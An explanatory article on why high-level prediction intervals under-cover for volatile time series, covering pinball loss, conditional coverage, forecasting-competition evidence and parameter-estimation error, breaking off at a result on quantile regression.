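# Why extreme-quantile prediction intervals under-cover for volatile time series, and how to check their coverage

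## Quantile forecasts, prediction intervals and nominal coverage

A forecast can be a single number or a range. A range with a stated probability of containing the future value, say 99%, is called a prediction interval. Retailers use prediction intervals to decide how much stock to hold, banks to judge how much they could lose in a day's trading, and water authorities to decide how high to build a dyke. For series that move erratically, these intervals are usually too narrow. Observations land outside them more often than the stated probability implies, often at least twice as often, and the excess relative to the implied rate tends to be largest for the intervals with the highest stated probability. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, already listed this problem among the reasons why people put little trust in interval forecasts.

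### One forecast and its terms

A bakery sells about 120 loaves a day. On Monday evening, its forecaster states that Tuesday's demand will lie between 68 and 172 loaves with 99% probability. The range from 68 to 172 is the prediction interval. Its nominal level is 99%, the probability the forecaster states, whether or not demand falls inside such intervals that often. If customers ask for 181 loaves on Tuesday, demand falls outside the interval, which counts as a miss.

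Each end of the interval is a quantile forecast, a value that the future observation should stay below with a stated probability. This forecaster has split the remaining 1% evenly, so 172 is the quantile forecast at level 0.995 and 68 the one at level 0.005. The even split is a convention. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that a 90% interval may leave 5% on each side or divide the 10% in infinitely many other ways, and that someone who does not know the division has trouble ranking two forecasters. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected American epidemic forecasts, removed the ambiguity by fixing the quantiles. Each team reported a median and eleven evenly split intervals with nominal levels from 10% to 98%, for a total of 23 quantile forecasts per target, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluating epidemic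 forecasts in an interval format*.

Often only one end of the interval matters. A baker who worries about running out needs only the upper limit. Banks similarly use value-at-risk (VaR), a quantile forecast of a trading loss, usually at the 99% level.

Suppose demand fell outside the baker's prediction intervals on 10 of 500 days. Empirical coverage, the share of observations that fell inside their intervals, is 490 out of 500, or 98%. This is below the nominal 99%, a shortfall called under-coverage.

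The stated probability applies to one observation at a time. Chatfield warns that when forecasters issue a separate interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much larger than the chance for any single month. For twelve 99% intervals with independent misses, it is about 11%.

The limits of 68 and 172 loaves come from the most common method, which Chatfield describes. They are the point forecast plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast errors (roughly, their typical size). Here the point forecast is 120 loaves and the standard deviation is 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the multiple is 2.58 for a 99% interval, which gives 120 ± 2.58 × 20, and 1.96 for a 95% interval. Much of the error in extreme intervals comes from the standard deviation or the multiple. The standard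 deviation may be too small or out of date, and the multiple may come from a distribution that the errors do not follow.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, and some textbooks call both confidence intervals. Chatfield uses "confidence interval" for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the bakery's long-run average demand, and "prediction interval" for a future observation, which is still random when the forecaster calculates the interval.

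A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval for the average. With 400 days of records and a standard deviation of 20 loaves, the 99% confidence interval for average daily demand runs from about 117 to 123 loaves, while the 99% prediction interval for tomorrow runs from 68 to 172. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval must still cover the day-to-day variation in demand. If a forecaster reports the confidence interval as a range for tomorrow's demand, demand will fall outside it on most days.

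### Notation, and a trap in it

Four symbols are enough for what follows:

- τ (tau) is the quantile level, the probability that the observation stays below the quantile forecast.
- α (alpha) is the miss rate that an interval's nominal level implies. An interval of nominal level 1 − α should miss with probability α.
- n is the number of observations used to build a forecast.
- T is the number of forecasts whose coverage someone checks.

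For the bakery, α is 0.01, the two values of τ are 0.005 and 0.995, and T is 500.

Papers use these letters differently, and the differences over α can mislead badly. Bracher and colleagues use α for the miss rate, as here, while Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses it for the quantile level. So "α = 0.01" means a 99% interval in the first paper and a forecast of the 1% quantile in the second. Chatfield uses α for the miss rate and, in the same chapter, for two unrelated model constants. In the documentation of sktime, a forecasting software library, τ is a future point in time. The word "hit" is also ambiguous. Askanazi and colleagues use it for an observation inside the interval, while much of the literature on bank risk uses it for an observation beyond the VaR forecast, which is a miss. The safest check is the size of the number, since a "hit rate" of 0.99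 and a "hit rate" of 0.01 probably describe the same forecast.

### What makes a series volatile

Volatility is the typical size of a series' unpredictable movements. The series that give forecasters trouble have some mixture of the following features.

The spread of a volatile series changes over time. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset in which each day's variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the square of the previous day's movement. The variance averages 1 in the long run. If the variance is 1 on a day with a movement of size 3, the next day's variance is 2.6. The standard deviation has then risen by 61% in one day, and a 99% interval has to widen by the same percentage to still cover 99% of outcomes.

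In a heavy-tailed series, extreme values are more frequent than a normal distribution with the same variance implies. A normal distribution puts about one observation in 16,000 more than four standard deviations from the mean. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, puts about one in 160 that far out when scaled to the same variance.

When a rival bakery closes, demand can jump from 120 to 200 loaves overnight. If the change lasts, a forecaster who relies on old records will miss day after day until the new level dominates the data.

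When a series has many zeros, an interval can cover more than its nominal level. If a spare part sells on one day in ten, its quantiles at levels 0.10 and 0.90 are both zero, because the quantile at level τ is the smallest value that the observation stays at or below with probability at least τ. The evenly split 80% interval therefore contains only zero, yet it covers 90% of days. The extra coverage is not the forecaster's fault, since no narrower interval exists.

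### What makes a quantile extreme

A quantile is extreme when few or none of the available observations lie beyond it. For an upper quantile at level τ, the expected number beyond it in a sample of n observations is n(1 − τ). A year of trading has about 250 days, so the expected number of daily losses above the 0.99 quantile is about 2.5.

| Observations available (n) | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 | τ = 0.995 | τ = 0.999 |
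|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 125 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The same quantile level can be ordinary for one series and extreme for another. Ten years of hourly electricity demand leave almost 900 observations above the 0.99 quantile, so a forecaster can estimate it almost directly from the data. The flood that a river exceeds in one year out of a hundred is the 0.99 quantile of its yearly maximum. Fifty years of measurements contain on average half an observation above that quantile, so any estimate will depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

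A coverage check compares the observed number of misses with the expected number, which is T × α for T forecasts of nominal level 1 − α. For the baker's 500 intervals, the expected number was 5.

### Under-coverage as a ratio of miss rates

The baker's prediction intervals had 98% coverage where the forecaster had promised 99%. That one-point shortfall meant 10 misses instead of the expected 5, so the bakery ran out of bread or threw away far too much of it twice as often as its owner had planned for.

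The ratio of the observed miss rate to the nominal one shows how serious under-coverage is. For a 99% interval that covers 98% of outcomes, the ratio is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. Losing one percentage point of coverage raises the ratio more at higher nominal levels. A drop from 50% to 49% gives a negligible ratio of 1.02, and a drop from 95% to 94% gives 1.2. A drop from 99.9% to 98.9% gives 11, so a safety margin that should fail once in a thousand days fails about once in ninety. Researchers have recorded coverage of 71% to 87% for nominal 95% intervals, which corresponds to ratios of 5.8 to 2.6.

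The ratio varies widely when misses are few. With 250 forecasts at the 99% level, each miss changes it by 0.4, so a ratio of 2 from one year of data may be due to chance. Distinguishing chance from a bad forecast requires a formal test.

### Pinball loss

Counting misses does not reveal how far off a forecast was, and a forecaster can game the count: an interval from zero to a million loaves never misses. Comparing quantile forecasts requires a score that also charges for excessive caution. The standard one is the pinball loss. For a quantile forecast q at level τ and an observation y, it is

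- τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q,
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

Take the bakery's upper limit, with q = 172 and τ = 0.995:

- demand of 182 costs 0.995 × 10 = 9.95,
- demand of 162 costs 0.005 × 10 = 0.05.

A forecast ten loaves too low incurs 199 times the loss of a forecast ten loaves too high. With these weights, the average loss is smallest when the forecast is the true quantile. Suppose demand exceeds the limit of 172 once in 200 days, the expected number for the 0.995 quantile. Raising the limit by one loaf would add 0.005 to the loss on each of the other 199 days, or 0.995 in total, and reduce it by 0.995 on the day of the miss, so the total would not change. With two misses in the 200 days, the higher limit would add 0.99 and remove 1.99, so the forecaster should raise it. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* gives the general result that the slope of the expected loss at q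 is the probability that the observation falls below q, minus τ, and that this slope is zero at the quantile.

At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, and the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Absolute error is therefore a score for medians, and Gneiting shows that it can be misleading when used to judge forecasts of the mean. In his simulation of the volatile asset, one forecaster knew the true variance every day and always issued the correct mean, while another, the "pessimist", issued 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the asset's distribution was so skewed that its median lay far below its mean. Someone who wants the 0.99 quantile has to ask for that quantile and score the forecasts with the pinball loss at τ = 0.99.

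Pinball loss is useful for ranking forecasts of the same observations, but a value such as 0.8 cannot be interpreted on its own, and a low value does not guarantee that coverage matches the nominal level. At extreme quantile levels, a few misses contribute much of the average loss, so the ranking can depend on two or three days with large misses.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Suppose now that calm and turbulent weeks alternate at the bakery, with a standard deviation of 10 loaves in calm weeks and 30 in turbulent ones, and that the forecaster issues 120 ± 70 every day. With normal errors, demand falls outside that range on about 2% of turbulent days and practically never on calm ones. The miss rate over all days is 1%, so marginal coverage, which is averaged over all occasions, matches the nominal 99%. Conditional coverage, which has to equal the nominal level given everything known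 when each forecast was made, fails in both kinds of week. In turbulent weeks, when misses probably do the most harm, they occur at twice the nominal rate of 1%. In calm weeks, the interval is almost three times as wide as it needs to be. An interval of ± 26 in calm weeks and ± 77 in turbulent ones would have had both marginal and conditional coverage of 99%.

*Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticized most of the literature for testing only average coverage, even where the spread of the errors plainly changed. Conditional coverage is a stronger property and much harder to achieve. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that a forecaster can guarantee marginal coverage without knowing the shape of the distribution, provided that past and future observations are interchangeable. Under the same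 conditions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage unless its intervals are, on average, infinitely wide. A forecaster who wants intervals that keep their coverage in volatile weeks therefore has to assume something about how volatility behaves, and the assumption may be wrong.

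## Fitted errors, forecast errors and the record of forecasting competitions

The baker's interval, 120 ± 2.58 × 20 loaves, uses 20 loaves as the standard deviation of the forecast errors. Forecasters usually estimate this standard deviation by fitting a model to past sales and measuring how far the model's values lie from the actual sales. These fitted errors tend to be smaller than the errors in forecasts of future sales, which is probably the biggest reason prediction intervals are too narrow.

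### Error terms, residuals and out-of-sample errors

Suppose that on 31 March the forecaster fits a model to the bakery's sales since January. The model treats each day's demand as a slowly changing level plus a random disturbance, which Chatfield calls the error term. The error term is a theoretical quantity that nobody observes. For 10 March the fitted model gives 118 loaves and the bakery sold 125, so the residual is 7. For 1 April the forecast is 121 loaves and customers ask for 139, so the out-of-sample error is 18.

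The forecaster fitted the model to data that included the sales of 10 March, then compared it with those same sales. The demand of 1 April was not in the fitting data. Chatfield writes that if the model is correct and conditions stay the same, one might expect both the residuals and the one-step-ahead forecast errors to behave like the model's error terms. In practice, out-of-sample errors typically have a larger variance, sometimes much larger. When Chatfield and Faraway fitted neural networks of various sizes to the airline data, the standard deviation of the errors was typically about twice as large outside the fitting sample as inside it. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters, which fitted the past better and forecast worse.

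When the standard deviation of errors is larger out of sample than the residuals suggest, the ratio of observed to nominal misses grows with the nominal level, even if the errors are normal. If it is 25% larger, a 95% interval misses 11.7% of the time, or 2.3 times as often as it should. A 99% interval misses 3.9 times as often as it should, and a 99.9% interval 8.5 times. If the standard deviation is twice as large, as with the neural networks, the 99% interval misses on one day in five.

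Part of the gap comes from trying several models and keeping the one with the smallest residuals, which may be the best model or only the luckiest. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and with 50 observations each one's residual standard deviation is about 10% too high or too low by chance. If those deviations were independent, the smallest of the ten would be about 15% too low on average, and a 99% interval built on it would miss 2.9% of the time. The shortfall is smaller in practice because candidates fitted to the same data have similar residuals. Chatfield finds it illogical that analysts admit their ignorance by searching through a wide class of models and then calculate intervals as if the chosen model were known to be true.

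### The M-competition

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from forecasting competitions, in which the organisers hold back the last part of each series and check the forecasts against it. Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran the M-competition on 1,001 series and published the results in 1982. They held back the last six observations of each annual series, eight of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series.

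Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, counted misses on these series both while fitting the models and while forecasting. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal rate during fitting, but much higher during forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. The excess misses appeared only on new data, whereas a badly wrong multiple, such as 1.96 where 3 was needed, would have produced too many misses during fitting as well.

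In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) forecast the same 1,001 series by exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent observations, with a trend that gradually flattens out. He measured the standard deviation of the fitted errors separately for each horizon and used the normal multiple of 1.96 to compute nominal 95% intervals. These covered 78.2% of the outcomes overall, 86.2% one step ahead and 74.4% eighteen steps ahead.

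Gardner also tried a much larger multiple, based on the Chebyshev inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean, so a 95% interval needs k = √20, or 4.47. These intervals covered 96.4% of the actual values. Because he used the same standard deviations throughout, his results at the 90% and 95% levels together show how often forecast errors exceeded four different multiples of the fitted standard deviation.

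| Multiple of the fitted standard deviation | Share beyond it if errors were normal | Share beyond it in Gardner's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 10% | 27.3% |
| 1.96 | 5% | 21.8% |
| 3.16 | 0.16% | 8.2% |
| 4.47 | 0.0008% | 3.6% |

Gardner did not test 99% intervals, but the table bounds their miss rate. These intervals use a normal multiple of 2.58, so they would have missed between 8.2% and 21.8% of outcomes, at least eight times the nominal 1%.

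The Chebyshev intervals did well partly by coincidence, because the inequality is very conservative and this roughly offset fitted standard deviations that were too small. Gardner warns that the method may not do as well on other data. In a subset of 111 series, the annual series had only about 20 observations each for fitting, and coverage on them was only 83.3%, against 63.3% for the normal intervals. At the 99% level, a Chebyshev interval would extend 10 standard deviations either side of the forecast, which for the bakery means 120 ± 200 loaves. Chatfield objects that such intervals can become too wide to be of much use.

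Prediction intervals were still too narrow when they came from a statistical model matched to each forecasting method. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) gave every exponential smoothing method such a model, so that software could choose among the methods automatically and calculate intervals for each. The paper applied this system to the series of the M-competition and its successor, M3. The 71% to 87% coverage of nominal 95% intervals mentioned earlier comes from these tests, on data not used to fit the models. Rob Hyndman later summarised the results in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on his blog Hyndsight.

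### M4 and M5

The M4 results, published in 2018, were better. The competition had 100,000 series and asked for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also had remarkably accurate intervals. One mixed statistical and machine-learning techniques, and the other combined seven statistical methods with one machine-learning method.

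In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) took the usual interval formula for an autoregressive model (one that predicts a series from its own past values) and added an inflation term. To choose its size, they withheld the last observations of the training data and looked for a value that gave reasonably good coverage there. The gap between empirical and nominal coverage at the 95% level averaged half a percentage point. They worked out this version after the competition had closed. Their actual entry, with 90% intervals and a cruder formula, had an average gap of 0.7 points, but 4.8 points on hourly series. The newer 90% intervals for monthly data were slightly too wide, as were the newer intervals for artificial series that the team built to resemble M4's annual data.

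M4 therefore shows that forecasters can avoid under-coverage at the 95% level by measuring coverage on withheld data and widening the intervals accordingly. It is weaker evidence about any single series, because coverage is averaged over thousands of series, and intervals that are too wide for steady series can offset intervals that are too narrow for erratic ones. Castle and colleagues also found that coverage varied with the period they withheld, perhaps more than one would expect.

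*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the next competition, which went further into the tails. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart at nine quantile levels from 0.005 to 0.995, which give a median and four intervals with nominal levels of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. The collection is large enough to test the 99% level, since one round of forecasts for all the series should produce about 428 misses if the intervals are calibrated. The misses are not independent, though, because many of the series are totals of others.

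*Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) compares the entries separately at each quantile level and each level of aggregation. Separating the quantile levels matters because an average over all nine mostly reflects the middle of the distribution. For normal errors, the smallest achievable pinball loss is about 28 times larger at the median than at the 0.995 quantile, so an entrant could do badly at 0.995 with little effect on the average.

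### Four sources of uncertainty

Hyndman's post, which R-bloggers republished in full, attributes the low coverage to sources of uncertainty that the intervals leave out. He names at least four:

- the random error term;
- the estimates of the model's parameters;
- the choice of model for the historical data;
- the continuation of the historical process into the future.

Standard intervals generally allow only for the random error term. Rob Hyndman wrote in 2014 that simulation could also account for uncertainty in the parameters and the choice of model, but that forecasters almost never did this because it took too long to compute.

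Chatfield thinks errors in a model's parameters usually matter less than errors in its structure. The effect of parameter error on coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and he would worry about it mainly with fewer than about 50 observations, many parameters and long horizons. Structural error does not shrink in this way, because more data will not correct a model of the wrong kind.

In *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), on his site freerangestats.info, the statistician Peter Ellis used simulation to separate the effect of estimating a model's parameters from the effect of choosing its form. He generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one known process, in which each change in the series depends on the previous change and the previous random shock. He fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When he gave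 the software the correct form and it estimated only the parameters, the 80% and 95% intervals covered slightly less than they should. When the software also had to choose the form, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further with each step ahead. The test was fairly easy, because the true process belonged to the family of models the software searched and stayed the same throughout.

In *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) simulated series of 120 observations to see which mistakes in the form of the model matter. In some series, each value was 0.85 times the previous one plus a random shock, so the series kept returning to its average. Others were random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock, with no pull back to an average. The table gives the coverage of nominal 80% intervals for several pairings of series and model. The standard intervals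 come from the model's own formula, and the empirical ones use the model's past out-of-sample errors, a method described below.

| True series | Model fitted | Standard, 1 step | Standard, 10 steps | Empirical, 1 step | Empirical, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to its average | Correct form | 78.7% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Returns to its average | Two unnecessary terms | 78.1% | 74.3% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
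| Returns to its average | Random walk | 79.6% | 91.6% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| Random walk | Returns to its average | 78.3% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| Returns to its average | Correct form, but forecasts too high by one standard deviation | 59.5% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 74.7% |

Including two unnecessary terms made almost no difference. The serious mistake was treating a wandering series as one that returns to its average, which left coverage 12.5 points short at ten steps. Treating a series that returns to its average as a random walk made the intervals far too wide, because a random walk's uncertainty keeps growing with the horizon while the real series' uncertainty levels off. Chatfield describes two models, one of each kind, that fitted the same data about equally well. The wandering model gave much wider intervals, which turned out to be the realistic ones.

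The results support Chatfield on this one decision about structure but qualify his claim elsewhere. Even the correct model form lost six points of coverage at ten steps because of parameter error, although 120 observations is well above his threshold of 50. The damaging mistake is also easy to make. When Lee and Scholtes applied a standard random-walk test to the series that returned to their average, it failed to rule out a random walk about 70% of the time.

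### When conditions change

A forecaster with the right model can still miss if the process changes. The trend of one of the M-competition's quarterly series changed drastically just after Gardner's fitting period, and only three of the next eight quarters fell inside his normal 95% intervals.

Intervals can even shrink before a change, as a recent case shows. *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?* (Mai and Kang, 2026) forecasts enrolment in individual degree programmes at Vietnamese universities. Its 90% intervals come from conformal prediction, which sets the width from past forecast errors, and the width varies with each programme's estimated volatility. The intervals covered 89.3% of programmes in 2024. In 2025 the government replaced separate early-admission rounds with a single round for all applicants. That year, the intervals calibrated on 2024 covered only 74.6% of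 the 2,179 programmes in the main comparison, a miss rate about two and a half times the intended 10%.

The average interval width fell from 65.6 students to 51.2 between the two years, while the average absolute error of the forecasts rose from 11.3 to 18.5. The volatility estimate depended partly on how closely programmes had filled their quotas the year before. The share that had filled them exactly had just risen from 38.7% to 62.8%, so the model estimated a spread 19.4% smaller than before. After the reform, only 10.4% of programmes filled their quotas exactly. Intervals of constant width did better on average, with 83.3% coverage, but their coverage was 92.0% in one fifth of the programmes and 65.8% in another. This suggests that the narrower intervals explain part of the under-coverage and the reform much of the rest.

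Even a better method may not have allowed for the reform. Chatfield doubts that any method works when the structure changes suddenly, and nobody could have estimated the probability of a change in admission rules from the enrolment records. On this view, a stated probability of 90% or 99% holds only if the future resembles the past, and nobody can calculate the probability that it will.

Across many series, breaks may be common enough for forecasters to measure their frequency. Castle and colleagues describe economic data as a mixture of small regular shocks and occasional large ones. To imitate M4's annual series, they gave each year a 1% chance of an extra shock more than five times the usual standard deviation. Intervals can allow for such breaks, and the M4 results suggest that this works on average at the 95% level. The case for this approach is much weaker for one series with a short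 history, or for a 99.9% interval, where a 1% yearly chance of a break is ten times the nominal miss rate of 0.1%.

Chatfield advises telling the user plainly that the interval assumes the future will be like the past, and issuing 90% or perhaps 80% intervals, which depend less on the tails. This advice suits a sales manager but does not help a bank or a water authority, which needs the extreme quantile itself.

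### Intervals from out-of-sample errors

If residuals are too small, the obvious remedy is to use out-of-sample errors instead. Williams and Goodman proposed this in 1971. Gardner remarked in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since, but computers have removed that objection.

In the version that Lee and Scholtes studied, a forecaster with 120 observations fits the model to the first 30, forecasts the 31st and records the error. The forecaster then moves the window forward one observation at a time and repeats this to the end of the series, which gives 90 errors. To make an 80% interval, the forecaster adds the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles of those errors to the next forecast. The empirical columns in the table above come from a variant that uses the errors' mean and standard deviation instead. If past forecasts were ten loaves too low on average, the errors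 are centred on ten and the whole interval moves up. This is why the last row of the table improves so much, from 59.5% to 79.3% one step ahead.

The window has to stay the same length. If it grew, the early errors would come from models fitted to much less data than the later ones, and the errors together would not represent the error of the next forecast. A short window leaves more errors but makes each forecast less accurate. With 120 observations, windows of 20 to 30 observations worked best.

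Lee and Scholtes also tried the method on monthly inflation-adjusted exchange rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies. Economists have long disagreed about whether such rates return to an average. The coverage of 80% intervals from the standard formula depended heavily on whether the model assumed that they do, but with out-of-sample errors it hardly depended on the model. Using out-of-sample errors helped less at the 95% level. One month ahead, with the model that assumes a return to an average, the standard 95% intervals already covered 95% of outcomes for Japan, France, Italy and the Netherlands. For Canada they covered 89%, and out-of-sample errors raised that only to 90% or 91%.

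Ninety errors are too few for a 99% interval, because their 0.005 and 0.995 quantiles are the smallest and largest errors. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it falls outside that range with probability 2/91, or 2.2%, more than twice the nominal rate of 1%. Reducing that probability to 1% takes 199 errors, and the interval's width still depends on only the smallest and largest of them.

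The method needs a process that stays the same over time, so the forecaster may first have to remove trends and seasonal patterns. It also pools errors from calm and turbulent periods, so its coverage is marginal, an average over both. In the exchange-rate data, a test for conditional coverage rejected the intervals in a few cases even though their average coverage was close to nominal.

### Combining models

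A forecaster who is unsure which model is right can combine several. Averaging point forecasts generally improves them, but how to combine their intervals is less obvious. Suppose one model forecasts 110 loaves and another 130, each with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging the limits of their 99% intervals gives 68 to 172, which is as wide as either model's own interval and so ignores the difference between the two forecasts. If the forecaster instead treats each model as equally likely to be right, that difference adds to the uncertainty, and the 99% interval widens to roughly 63 to 177.

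Bayesian model averaging is a formal version of this that weights each model according to how plausible the data make it. Chatfield describes Draper's application of it to ten econometric models that predicted the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. None of the ten models' own intervals contained the actual price. Draper's analysis suggested that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only kind analysts count. With normal errors, a 99% interval based on that 20% alone would miss about a quarter of the time.

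A cruder rule takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, here 58 to 182. freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) illustrates it with monthly accidental deaths in the United States. A single bad model can make the combined interval uselessly wide. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested the rule on the series from the M-competition and M3 and on a collection of tourism data. For seasonal series, it gave better results than the individual models at the 95% level, and good ones overall at that level, but it covered too much at the 80% level in the M3 and tourism data. Exponential smoothing alone already reached or exceeded its nominal coverage on the seasonal tourism series. For non-seasonal series, even the combined intervals were too narrow at both levels in all three collections.

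## Errors in the estimated parameters

A forecaster estimates a model's parameters from a limited record. A plug-in interval is calculated as if those estimates were the true values, so its coverage tends to fall below the nominal level even when every assumption about the series is correct. The intervals simulated by Lee and Scholtes and by Ellis covered too little because of errors in the estimated parameters, although the models had the right form.

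### A normal sample of 20

Suppose the bakery's daily demand is normal and independent from day to day, with a constant mean and standard deviation. The forecaster has 20 days of records, with an average of 120 loaves and a sample standard deviation, s, of 20. The plug-in 99% interval is 120 ± 2.58 × 20. Across all the 20-day samples the forecaster might have had, intervals built this way miss the next day's demand 2.1% of the time instead of 1%. The 95% intervals miss it 7.1% of the time instead of 5%.

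Two errors are at work. The average of 20 days differs from the true mean, and s differs from the true standard deviation. For normal data their combined effect has an exact form. The gap between tomorrow's demand and the sample average, divided by s√(1 + 1/n), follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The exact interval is therefore

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t is the quantile of that distribution at level 1 − α/2. R. A. Fisher derived this interval in 1935, according to the short history that Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) give in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*. For n = 20 at the 99% level, t is 2.86 and the full multiple of s is 2.93, so the bakery's interval widens from 68–172 loaves to 61–179.

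The table shows how often plug-in intervals miss for three sample sizes.

| n | Nominal 95% | Nominal 99% | Nominal 99.9% | Exact multiple of s at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.46% | 2.93 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.20% | 2.71 |
| 250 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.12% | 2.60 |

Chatfield's advice to worry about parameter error mainly below 50 observations looks reasonable in the 95% column. In the 99.9% column, intervals estimated from 50 observations still miss twice as often as they should. A full year of trading days nearly removes the problem, but only if the spread is constant. A forecaster who distrusts old data because volatility keeps changing may be estimating today's spread from a few weeks of data.

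Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, tested the t-based formula on the NASDAQ-100 stock index. They split 4,000 trading days into blocks of 50, used each block to estimate the loss that should be exceeded on 5% of days, and counted the days in the next block when the loss exceeded that estimate. These misses occurred on 6.1% of days with the plug-in forecast and 5.5% with the t-based one. They then repeated the test on simulated normal returns, where estimation error was the only possible source of excess misses. Over 10,000 repetitions, the plug-in forecast missed 5.7% of the time and the t-based one 5.0%. The correction therefore removed a little over half of the excess in the real data. The rest presumably arose because the returns were not normal or not equally volatile throughout.

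Simulation allows the same comparison for models with no exact formula, because the true parameters are known. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) did this for a method that insurers could use to forecast claims from tables of past payments. Nominal 95% intervals covered between 94.7% and 95.7% of outcomes at every table size when computed with the true parameters, but with estimated parameters they covered 81.0% on the smallest tables and 93.6% on the largest.

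### Why errors in the spread do not cancel

A prediction interval can under-cover even when the estimate of the spread is right on average. Suppose the true standard deviation is 20 loaves, and the forecaster's estimate is 16 half the time and 24 the other half. The 99% interval is then ± 41 loaves or ± 62. The narrow one misses 3.9% of the time and the wide one 0.2%, an average of about 2.1%. Narrowing the interval adds 2.9 percentage points of misses, while widening it by the same amount removes only 0.8, because the correct interval misses only 1% of the time.

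In general, let R be the estimated standard deviation divided by the true one, with mean 1 and variance v. For normal errors and a normal multiple z, the coverage of the interval for a given R is

C(R) = 2Φ(zR) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The slope of this function, 2zφ(zR), where φ is the normal density, is positive but shrinks as R grows. Coverage is therefore a concave function of the estimated spread: its graph bends downwards. The second derivative at R = 1 is −2z³φ(z). In a Taylor expansion around R = 1, the first-order term averages to zero because R averages 1, and the second-order term contributes half the second derivative times v. Average coverage is therefore approximately

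1 − α − z³φ(z)v.

With v = 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 20% in the spread, the formula gives:

| Nominal level | z | Promised miss rate | Loss of coverage | Resulting miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 20% | 1.5 points | 21.5% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 5% | 1.8 points | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 1% | 1.0 point | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 0.1% | 0.25 points | 0.35% | 3.5 |

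The coverage loss in percentage points peaks at a nominal level of about 92% and then declines. The nominal miss rate declines much faster, so the excess relative to it keeps growing, roughly in proportion to z⁴. The last row understates the miss rate because a second-order expansion is inaccurate that far into the tail. If R is normal, a direct calculation gives a miss rate of 0.6% at the 99.9% level, six times the nominal 0.1%.

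For normal data, v is about 1/(2n), so v = 0.04 corresponds to about 12 observations. Heavy tails make the spread harder to estimate: if the errors follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, it takes about 50 observations to reach the same v.

Error in the estimated mean reduces coverage for the same reason, but in the tails it matters less than error in the spread. If the estimated mean has variance w relative to the variance of the series, the loss of coverage is about zφ(z)w. With w = 1/n and v = 1/(2n), the loss from error in the spread is z²/2 times the loss from error in the mean, which is about 0.8 times at the 80% level and 3.3 times at 99%.

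Tian and colleagues give a general expansion for parametric models, in which the coverage of a plug-in quantile forecast equals the nominal level plus a constant divided by n, plus smaller terms. The constant depends on the bias and variance of the estimates and on the curvature of coverage as a function of the parameters. It could in principle be positive, but for the spread it is negative because coverage is concave in the spread.

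### Quantile regression with many parameters

A forecaster can avoid estimating a spread by modelling the quantile directly. Quantile regression does this by choosing the coefficients that minimize the average pinball loss on past data. The baker's 0.99 quantile might be an intercept plus multiples of yesterday's demand, the temperature and other variables. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but its coefficients still contain estimation error.

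Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out what that error costs. In their setting the outcome is a linear function of d features plus noise, the true quantile is therefore linear too, and the regression uses the correct form. Their theorem states that with n observations and a small ratio d/n, a quantile forecast at level τ above one half covers about

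τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n.

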